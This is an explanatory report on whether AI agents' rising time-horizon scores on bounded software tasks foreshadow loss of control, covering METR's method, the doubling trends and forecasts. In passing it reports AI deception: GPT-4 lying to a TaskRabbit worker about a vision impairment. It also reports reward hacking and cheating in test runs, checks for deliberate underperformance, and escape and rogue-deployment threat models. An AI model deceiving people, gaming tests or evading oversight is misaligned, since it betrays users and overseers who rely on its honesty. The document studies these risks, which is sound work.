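# Whether AI agents' results on short tasks are an early warning of dangerous AI

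## What do tests on short tasks measure, and what danger might they foretell?

AI agents are AI models that act over many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. Researchers test them on self-contained tasks, mostly in software, that have fixed instructions, a fixed end and a way to score the result. These tasks take a skilled person anywhere from a few seconds to a few days. Agents' results have improved quickly, and some researchers treat the improvement as an early sign of systems that could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Others think the tests cover too little of what a catastrophe would require. The question matters in practice because many leading developers have committed to choosing safeguards based on measured capabilities, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025).

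### Agents, scaffolds and a sample task

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. The scaffold shows the model its instructions, runs the command the model writes in reply, adds the output to the text the model sees next, and repeats the process until the model submits an answer. A scaffold can be as simple as the one in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* of March 2023, a loop that executed the model's code and printed the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts, describes agents with a computer interface, a web browser and a memory for important details. A better scaffold can raise the same model's score, so a test result reflects both the model and its scaffold.

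One task that Kwa and colleagues used is called munge_data. The agent receives data in JSON, a common text format, along with example files that show the same kind of data before and after a conversion. It has to infer the conversion rules from the examples and write a Python script that applies them. It would normally open a few files, guess at the rules, write a first version of the script, run it on the examples, look for mismatches and fix the script.

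A program grades each submission, and where the grade is a matter of degree, Kwa and colleagues use a threshold to convert it into success or failure. For most of the longer tasks, the threshold is the target score that human testers also had to reach. They ran each agent about eight times on each task and recorded how often it succeeded. They rate munge_data at 56 minutes of human time. Such ratings are usually the geometric mean of the times of people who succeeded, though the researchers had to estimate the ratings for 21 tasks. One of the shortest tasks, a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. One eight-hour task is to make a tool that simulates financial trades run about thirty times faster.

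This procedure measures skill under favourable conditions. In munge_data, somebody else chose the goal, supplied the necessary files and made sure a program could check the answer. Nothing in the environment worked against the agent. The result shows what the agent can do when instructed, but not its propensity, meaning what it tends to do when it has the choice. Kwa and colleagues use success rates on 170 tasks to calculate an agent's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap" in such tests, where AI systems often perform impressively in controlled settings but worse in real conditions.

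### The dangers at issue

The danger that dominates the debate is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Published definitions disagree about how severe the situation must be. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the definition from the International AI Safety Report, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) sets a lower threshold, under which developers have lost control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. The choice of definition affects what a test could foretell. When an agent deletes the wrong database, its developers have briefly failed to steer it. A rogue deployment, in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge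 or permission, is far more serious. Skill at small tasks could make incidents like the deletion more likely without making a rogue deployment more likely.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists abilities that would help AI systems undermine control: autonomous action and planning, evasion of oversight, persuasion, earning or seizing money and computing power, cyberattack, and AI research. Bounded software tasks overlap heavily with cyberattack and AI research, and hardly at all with persuasion. The contributors adopted the February 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that existing abilities were still insufficient for a loss of control, so that judgement does not account for models released in the ten months since.

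Agents that automate AI research would be dangerous indirectly. Much of that research consists of writing code, running experiments and reading the results, so agents that do it well could help to build stronger successors, which could then do the same work better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes this feedback among the factors that could speed up progress. An agent that passes a test of these skills might itself be harmless, but the systems that follow it could be dangerous, and they might arrive before anyone has worked out how to test or contain them.

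An agent doesn't have to escape to cause large-scale harm such as a cyberattack, since a person can direct it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities that people find in some critical software by more than 1,000%. This also helps defenders, who have to find a flaw before they can repair it. Of all the dangers, cyberattack most resembles the tests, because an intrusion often has a definite goal that a program can check, such as reading a protected file, while evading human oversight for months does not.

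### Three meanings of "precursor"

A precursor is an ability or behaviour that appears before a dangerous one and makes it more likely or brings it closer. Writers on AI risk use the word for three relationships, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

A precursor may be a component skill, one that an agent would use in carrying out the dangerous act. For example, writing a convincing email is a component of phishing, or tricking someone into handing over a password. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, use "precursory capabilities" in this sense and order them by how close they are to a danger that developers must not reach. To support a claim about components, researchers need a step-by-step account of the dangerous act, tests that match the steps, and evidence that an agent can join the steps together. Suppose that an operation has twelve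 steps, that an agent completes each with a probability of 90%, and that any failure ends the attempt. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the whole operation with a probability of 0.9¹², or about 28%. At 99% per step, the figure is about 89%. A modest gain on single steps can therefore make an unreliable agent reliable, but an agent that scores well on single steps can still be unlikely to finish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that strong performance on a reasoning task does not establish reliable planning or execution, yet several moderate abilities may add up to effective action within a suitable workflow.

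An early warning can also be a statistical leading indicator, a quantity that rises before the dangerous ability arrives, whether or not it contributes to that ability. The time horizon is the obvious example. Converting JSON files is not a step in an escape, but scores on such tasks might rise along with the general competence that an escape would need. Such a claim should be judged by how well the indicator has predicted the ability in the past. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) shows how demanding it is to establish such a record, even in the much easier setting of predicting when particular abilities will appear during a neural network's training. Its warning combines a signal inside the network with a signal in the network's behaviour, because either alone sometimes raises false alarms. The ability then appeared between 1.11 and 1.36 times as far into training as the warning.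 The paper's minimum standard for any early-warning claim includes a stated lead time, a limit on false alarms, a precise criterion for the event, and a rule that the researchers fix before they see the outcome. It also includes testing on negative cases, some of them chosen because they are likely to set off the signal although the ability never appears.

Nobody can meet that standard for loss of control, because there are no past cases to check the indicator against. Researchers can only test whether the time horizon predicts lesser events that they can observe, and then argue that loss of control would resemble those events.

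Another kind of precursor is a necessary condition, an ability without which the danger cannot arise. If an agent must be able to set up a language model on a new server before it can copy itself, then an agent that cannot do so cannot replicate. Failing a test of this ability is more informative than passing it, which proves little because the agent may lack other necessary abilities. Researchers must show that the agent has no workaround, since one that cannot configure a server might pay a person to do it. They must also show that the failure was real, which depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives a reason to doubt many claims of necessity, because a narrow ability can have large consequences if it operates through a powerful interface or affects a critical decision.

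### The first tests, in 2023

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR, began the practice of testing agents on steps towards acting dangerously on their own. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions of the model, but not the final one, and did not let ARC fine-tune it (train it further). ARC's tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up an open-source language model on a new server, hiding traces of activity, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

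In one episode, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether the customer was a robot, and GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment. The exchange drew more attention than the testers had expected, but it showed only a minor component skill, and GPT-4 could not carry out the larger plan to which such a trick would belong. ARC's *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations we did*, which covers both GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude, reports that the models could not carry out the dangerous activities but succeeded at several of the necessary components. ARC added that further improvement was making the danger harder to rule out.

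Later in 2023 ARC Evals published a fuller study, which it said was meant to provide "early warnings" of dangerous capabilities. The study focused on autonomous replication and adaptation, which is an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles in the outside world. The team built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them twelve tasks. The easiest was to find information in a file, and one of the hardest was to download an open-source language model and fine-tune it to handle longer texts. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on the harder ones.

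In the phishing task, a GPT-4 agent made only partial progress. It had to obtain a real student's Harvard login details by email; the student had volunteered for the test. The agent researched another person with the same name and included the wrong details in its message. It made an unconvincing login page but never got it online, because it kept clicking on the wrong element of a web-hosting site.

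ARC Evals chose the twelve tasks so that an agent unable to perform almost all of them would probably be incapable of autonomous replication. From the agents' failures, the team concluded that casual users of these models were unlikely to be able to create dangerous autonomous agents. The team did not claim to have found the upper limit of the models' abilities, with good reason. The released version of GPT-4, after fine-tuning unrelated to replication, completed three more tasks than an early version.

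The team also argued that risk depends on how AI systems behave in real environments, while the benchmarks of the time mostly measured short, self-contained exercises such as multiple-choice tests and programming contests. Its own tasks only partly fixed this problem. The testers intercepted the agents' emails, played the part of the student, and kept the fake websites offline. Those precautions were right, but they meant that no agent ever had to deal with a wary stranger or a working security team. The models tested are now several generations old, so their failures are not evidence of what agents can do today.

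### Two readings of rising scores

According to the early-warning view, rising scores on short tasks are a meaningful sign of future loss of control or catastrophe. Scores rise largely because agents reason better, use tools better and recover from mistakes faster, and an agent would use the same abilities to escape, automate research or carry out a cyberattack. Measuring the trend therefore gives people time to prepare before those abilities become dangerous.

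On the sceptical reading, the scores are weak evidence about such dangers, even if they help show how useful agents are. The tests supply the goal, the materials and quick feedback, whereas a catastrophe would involve long, unstructured work against people who resist. It would also depend on the access people give agents and on what the agents tend to do, and a score for completed tasks measures neither.

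Some recent evidence favours the sceptics. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores AI systems on a combination of misaligned motive, ability to do harm and evasion of monitoring. Larger models and reasoning models tended to score higher, as the early-warning view predicts, but among the most capable systems, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ranking no longer followed general capability.

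Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties that loss of control would involve, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They checked whether each study measured the intended property, covered its full scope and had results that would hold outside the laboratory. None did well on the last criterion, and the reviewers rated loss of control only "weakly plausible" on the evidence from systems available up to mid-2025. This rating describes the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of loss of control, so it offers little comfort. They found two studies of autonomous replication, the ability that ARC had set out to test, and the results were opposite. They add that responsible researchers may be unable to run fully realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities.

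## How do task results become a time horizon, and how fast has it grown?

Researchers can rarely test the most dangerous abilities directly, so much of the debate relies on a figure they can measure, the time horizon. METR, the non-profit that grew out of ARC Evals, introduced it in March 2025. AI models quickly reach the top of most benchmarks, and nobody can say whether 80% on one benchmark is better than 40% on another. Kwa and colleagues wanted one scale for models as far apart as GPT-2 (2019) and the agents of 2025, so they measured tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them.

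The time a task takes humans works as a scale because agents have particular trouble with long tasks. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents often seem to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with single steps. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the logarithm of human time accounts for roughly 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates.

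### From tasks to success rates

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. To measure models from before 2023, the team also wrote 66 one-step questions, called Software Atomic Actions, that take a person one to 30 seconds.

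The human testers were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asked them to work as quickly as possible. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, they succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. Human time is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so an HCAST task that one person solves in 30 minutes and another in two hours counts as one hour.

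These people came to each task without knowing the project. A two-hour rating therefore means that the task would take a new employee or a freelancer about two hours, and somebody who had worked on the same code for years might need much less time. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the staff who maintained it.

METR then prepares the agent by trying the model on a small development set, choosing a scaffold that suits it and fixing failures unrelated to its ability. Staff run the agent on a separate test set, now six times per task, because an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Each run has a limit on time and on how much text the model may process. Afterwards, programs and human reviewers look for reward hacking, in which an agent passes by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead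 of doing the work, and the reviewers correct the scores. METR then has, for each task, its human time and the fraction of runs in which the agent succeeded.

### Fitting the curve

If an agent solved every task under an hour and failed every longer one, its horizon would be obvious. Real agents fail some short tasks and solve some long ones, so METR fits a smooth curve to the results. It uses logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how a probability changes with some other quantity. The method works with the odds of success, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. It assumes that the natural logarithm of the odds falls in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises:

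log-odds of success = a − b · log₂(human time)

The number a reflects the agent's general level, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time human time doubles. For each agent, the software finds the a and b that make that agent's successes and failures most probable. Some tasks come in families of similar exercises, so METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones.

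At the 50% horizon, success and failure are equally likely. The odds are 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so:

0 = a − b · log₂(human time)

human time = 2^(a/b)

Kwa and colleagues write the same curve in terms of the horizon h, as log-odds = β(log h − log t), where t is human time and the logarithms are natural. Their β equals b divided by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2.

An agent with a horizon of 60 minutes and a b of 0.6 has an a of about 3.54, since log₂(60) is about 5.91. A 15-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which gives odds of about 3.3 to 1 and a 77% chance of success. A four-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the chance of success is about 23%.

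The 80% horizon is the human completion time at which an agent's odds of success are 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, and dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.31 halvings. Halving 60 minutes 2.31 times gives about 12 minutes.

| Human time | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3.54 | 97% |
| 12 minutes | 1.39 | 80% |
| 15 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 0.6 | 65% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
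| 2 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 4 hours | −1.2 | 23% |
| 8 hours | −1.8 | 14% |

The ratio between the two horizons depends only on b. Here the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon, and for the models in the 2025 paper it was typically four to six times shorter. A smaller b gives a flatter curve and a wider gap. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours and implies an 80% horizon of just over one hour. The straight line is an assumption, and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that it fits poorly between 2 and 30 minutes.

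### Reading a horizon

A one-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up less and often write a program in one go. If an agent solves 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems in a row, METR counts this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could have divided the work among them. METR reserves long ratings for work that nobody can easily split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault.

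An agent also fails some tasks shorter than its horizon. The agent in the example fails about 3% of one-minute tasks and more than a third of half-hour tasks. Extending its curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about 18 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. For anyone worried about an operation with many steps, reliability on short tasks may matter more than the 50% horizon.

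Succeeding "half the time" at the horizon could mean that an agent solves half of the tasks every time, or that it solves each task on half of its attempts. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people is therefore a rough guide to whether an agent can do it, and other features of the task matter a good deal.

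### The trend in the March 2025 paper

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizon of each leading model against its release date. The points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means the horizon grew roughly exponentially. It doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, from 2019 to early 2025. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

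On the original suite, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. OpenAI's o3, which the researchers added when they revised the paper, reached about 110 minutes. From GPT-2 to o3, the horizon doubled a little under twelve times in just over six years.

The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is 166 to 240 days. To calculate it, the researchers randomly sampled task families from their own suite, allowing repeats, then sampled tasks within those families and runs within those tasks, and recalculated the trend. They did this 10,000 times. The interval shows how much the result might have changed with another set of similar tasks. It doesn't account for the possibility that all the tasks differ from the work people care about.

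The researchers were more confident in the trend than in any single horizon. If a suite contains tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long, but the growth rate changes much less. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) also found a stable trend, with doubling times that changed by less than 10% in every variation. Measuring horizons at an 80% success rate instead of 50% also made little difference to the growth rate, with 80% horizons doubling every 204 days.

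To see what had improved, the team read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its failed runs, compared with only two for o1. The most common problem for o1 was giving up too early, which happened in 16 of its failed runs and eight of GPT-4's, although o1 was failing at harder tasks. The samples are small, but the results fit the idea that longer horizons came partly from agents recovering better from their mistakes.

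Growth already seemed to be speeding up, as o3's horizon was further above the long-run trend line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). Kwa and colleagues extended the long-run line and projected that the horizon would pass one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

### Time Horizon 1.1 and its saturation

The original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, too few to measure the best models of late 2025 with any precision. In January 2026 METR replaced it with the suite described in *Time Horizon 1.1*, which had 228 tasks, 31 of them that long. METR added 73 HCAST tasks, dropped 15 others and revised 53. The changes mostly fixed confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities for reward hacking. Human testers had timed only five of the 31 long tasks, and METR relied on estimates for the rest.

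METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. These are some of the results in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Original suite (170 tasks) | Time Horizon 1.1 (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
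| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The intervals are wide on both suites, though the new suite narrowed them for the most capable models. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR also changed the software it used to run the tests, but this had much less effect than the change of tasks.

Horizon estimates for older models mostly fell and those for newer models mostly rose, which made the recent trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days (interval 107 to 161) on Time Horizon 1.1, compared with 165 days (129 to 211) on the original suite. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days on Time Horizon 1.1 and 109 on the original suite, though METR gave no intervals for those two figures. Differences in doubling time compound, so a horizon that doubles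 every 207 days grows about 3.4-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 131 days grows about sevenfold and one that doubles every 89 days about 17-fold.

Part of this apparent speed-up came from the new tasks. METR thought that they probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, so that the two suites measured slightly different trends. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days on both suites, but METR had not retested GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used their old horizons in both calculations.

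Within weeks the new suite was also too easy. On 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software tasks in the suite with estimated human times above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. To find the point at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails. With so few of those left, a few results could move the estimate by many hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, called the suite "nearly saturated".

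In March METR also corrected an error in its calculation. Its software had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, but the January figures in the table do not. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

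### The November 2026 update

METR published its next results, on harder tasks, on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the time horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the added tasks include some with far longer estimated human times than the old ones, and open-ended tasks that need judgment, on which the models did worse. Faisal also points out that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the upper end of the scale depends more on expert opinion, and less on timed attempts, than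 the scale in the 2025 paper did.

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means tenfold growth in a year. That is nearly twice the pace in the March 2025 paper, but it falls between the two recent rates on Time Horizon 1.1, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The update supports the view that growth has been faster in recent years, but by itself it is not evidence that growth sped up further during 2026. Newsroom America and Faisal both write that the original chart showed a doubling about every four months. That was roughly the recent rate, but the original paper's headline figure was seven months.

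The new level does not continue the series from the spring. If the horizon had started at 12 hours in February and doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 68 hours by November. The estimate for Opus 4.6 may have been too high, since starting at 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, would have led to about 30 hours. The new tasks may also be harder for AI than older tasks of the same human length. Either way, joining the two figures into one line would give a doubling time longer than 3.6 months, and readers might wrongly conclude that progress had slowed. Doubling times are much safer to estimate within a single suite.

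A model with a horizon of a working week would still fail about half the time on tasks of that length. But growth during 2026 surprised some of the people who follow it most closely. In January, Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with roughly a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By March she thought that forecast was much too low. Her forecast was for METR's older tasks, so the November result doesn't settle whether it was right.

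A working month is a little over four working weeks, so a one-month horizon is about two doublings away. If the pace of 3.6 months per doubling holds, AI agents would reach it during 2027, well before the mid-2028 to mid-2031 period that Kwa and colleagues projected. To confirm that they had reached it, METR would need a good number of tasks that take a skilled person a month or more, and credible estimates of how long each one takes.

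## Why might these scores be an early warning?

A one-month horizon in 2027 would matter a great deal to anyone who employs programmers. Whether it would also bring loss of control closer depends on an argument whose parts appear in METR's papers and progress reports and in essays by people who work on AI risk. In its strongest form it has five steps:

1. The rising time horizon reflects a real growth of ability.
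2. That ability carries over to long, open-ended work.
3. Such work includes what a system would need to do to escape human control.
4. The same ability speeds up AI research, so stronger systems follow sooner.
5. Some systems would use the ability against their operators' wishes.

### The case for each step

The main reason to believe that ability is really growing (step 1) is that the trend has lasted for years, across models from several companies. METR has also found similar exponential trends outside software, though the horizons differ from field to field. The method does not force the results onto a line, because it calculates each model's horizon without using the model's release date. Drew Nguyen and Fithian make this point and do not dispute the exponential growth, though they criticise other aspects of METR's statistics.

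The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, also began to rise faster in 2024. In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) doubts that this independently confirms the speed-up. Benchmarks are shaped partly by the models that exist when they are made, so the same distortion could affect both measures. This objection is stronger against the recent speed-up than against the six-year rise.

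Step 2, that the ability carries over to long work, is harder to show. Cotra argues for it on the grounds that longer projects are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, because each action depends on all the previous ones. A month of software work is easier to split up, and a project of several years nearly always has milestones that different people can work on at once. Cotra suspects that many long projects are really collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that consistently finish 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning the work and others carrying it out.

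She thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. But agents cost little to run and don't tire of tedious work, so they can keep far more detailed records than human teams do. With such records, the approach might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

This argument applies much better to long tasks than to open-ended ones. Developers have improved their models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Newsroom America notes that this method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal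 work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

METR connects its tests to escape from human control (step 3). METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) lists among its aims "better predictors of capabilities which could lead to loss of control", along with a better understanding of how benchmark scores relate to real-world abilities. By including the second aim, METR admits that the connection is still uncertain. The argument for a connection is that an escape would probably involve writing software, setting up servers and getting past unexpected obstacles for days or weeks. In 2023 agents could barely complete such tasks one at a time, which was a good reason to think that they couldn't escape. Higher scores weaken that reason, even if they don't show that an agent could manage the whole operation.

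The speed-up of AI research (step 4) is the step most closely connected to the tests, since some of METR's tasks are machine learning research problems. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, agents may match human researchers at challenging months-long projects in under a decade if recent trends hold. In some economic models, automated research would then produce many years of progress in months. Agents could speed up research while following every instruction, so step 4 doesn't depend on step 5.

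A time horizon provides almost no evidence that systems would act against their operators' wishes (step 5). METR's evidence on this comes from examining what models do during the tests. Before GPT-5's release, METR used an AI system to review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the review found many cases of cheating, but also helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Cheating on a programming test is very different from resisting shutdown, but step 5 requires only that some systems misbehave, and companies run a great many agents.

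### Which conclusions need which steps

People who accept the first few steps sometimes write as if they had established the last, and critics of the last sometimes dismiss the whole argument. The conclusions need different premises:

| Conclusion | Steps needed | What else must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Agents will soon complete much longer software tasks | 1 | The trend continues |
| Agents may soon be capable of escaping control | 1, 2, 3 | The trend continues |
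| Dangerous abilities may arrive sooner than past growth implies | 1, 2 (for research work), 3, 4 | Shortages of computing power or other inputs don't cancel the speed-up |
| Agents will escape control | 1, 2, 3, 5 | Safeguards fail |
| An escape will cause a catastrophe | 1, 2, 3, 5 | Safeguards fail, and the escaped systems do harm on a very large scale |

A conclusion that depends on several premises can be much less likely than any one of them. Suppose someone gives each of the first three steps an 80% probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. The probability that agents become capable of escape is then 0.8³, or about 51%. If the same person sees a 30% chance that a capable system would try to escape, and a 30% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it, the probability of an actual escape is about 5%. These inputs are invented, but the example shows how one person can consistently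 take the warning seriously and think the catastrophe is unlikely. A 5% chance of losing control may be enough to justify preparing for it.

A warning about misuse doesn't depend on step 5 either, because a person who directs an agent to carry out a cyberattack supplies the bad intention.

### How much time a warning would give

The practical value of a warning depends on how long people have to respond. Kinniment and colleagues put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on the checkable tasks in METR's new suite. That is only about two-thirds of the 40-hour working week in Faisal's account. The time until a longer horizon follows from the number of doublings:

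months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

Dividing the 167 hours of a working month by 27 gives 6.2, and log₂(6.2) is about 2.6, so the horizon has to double 2.6 times. A working year of 2,000 hours is 74 times the current horizon, or 6.2 doublings. The table uses METR's recent doubling time and the slower one from the March 2025 paper:

| Target horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
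|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | about 9 months (autumn 2027) | about 18 months (mid-2028) |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | about 22 months (autumn 2028) | about 43 months (mid-2030) |

Suppose a government wants a safeguard in place before agents reach a one-month horizon, and the safeguard takes a year to build. At the slower pace, the horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year, so work would have to begin when it reaches about 51 hours, and the government has roughly six months to decide. At the faster pace, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, so work should have begun at about 17 hours, and the government is already late. This is the best reason to watch the trend before any single model looks dangerous.

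The extrapolation starts from a horizon of 27 hours, but fairly large errors in that figure have a limited effect on the dates. ErnestScribbler estimates that a systematic error in the human times could make horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move every date in the table by about four months at the faster pace or eight at the slower one. If the horizon on real work were 33 times shorter, as in Naam's comparison with OpenAI, the dates would be five doublings later, or 18 months at the faster pace. The delay could be much longer, because Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

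It also assumes a constant doubling time. METR has seen no evidence of a slowdown, but growth that will eventually level off can look exponential at first, and the data so far can't show where a ceiling might be. The doubling time could instead shorten if agents speed up AI research.

An operation that couldn't survive a failure would need better than even odds of success. If the 80% horizon remains about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, agents would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability later than at 50%, by about eight months at the faster pace and 16 months at the slower one.

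The figures for a working year are much less certain than those for a month. If long projects are collections of shorter tasks, as Cotra suggests, agents might complete a year's work long before tests showed a one-year horizon. Delays in testing also shorten the warning. METR measures public models, doesn't test every important release, and sometimes publishes a result well after testing begins.

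### A forecast made in January 2026

Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour horizon at the end of 2026 is specific enough to compare with what happened. She made it on 14 January, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon at about five hours. The growth rate since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she forecast more because growth might have sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. Later that month, METR published a faster trend, with the horizon doubling every 131 days. At that rate, it would grow from five hours to about 40 in the 13 months from the release of Opus 4.5 to the end of 2026. Her forecast gave about a 20% chance of a horizon at least that long.

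By 5 March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she no longer found it very plausible that agents would still struggle with half of 24-hour tasks in December. She now guessed that their time horizon would be more than 100 hours on the kinds of tasks in METR's suite, if anyone could measure it. Some of her evidence came from outside that suite. Agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer), and had moved a large game to a new system, each of which would take a person working alone weeks or months. These jobs had unusually exact specifications, and she thought agents already had horizons above 100 hours on such work.

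Cotra's January and March predictions were both about METR's older tasks, on which the horizon could be well above the November figure of 27 hours. So although 27 hours is close to her January median and only about a quarter of her March guess, this does little to show whether she was right to change her mind.

Her revision shows how unstable such forecasts can be. Although she is a knowledgeable forecaster, she raised her central guess at least fourfold in seven weeks, largely because of one new model. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a fourfold change shifts the date when agents are expected to reach any given horizon by about seven months. In the faster scenario, that is most of the time left before they reach a one-month horizon.

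### The comparison with carbon dioxide

Jacob Steinhardt (2026), in *Building technology to drive AI governance*, compares METR's trend in time horizons with the Keeling curve, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide that Charles David Keeling began in 1958. Governments learned from public measurements of carbon dioxide and temperature that the climate was changing and how fast, and these measurements became a foundation of climate policy. Steinhardt thinks time horizons can similarly help people follow the growth of AI and choose thresholds for regulation. Agents that work unsupervised for a week pose very different problems from agents that can manage only a few minutes.

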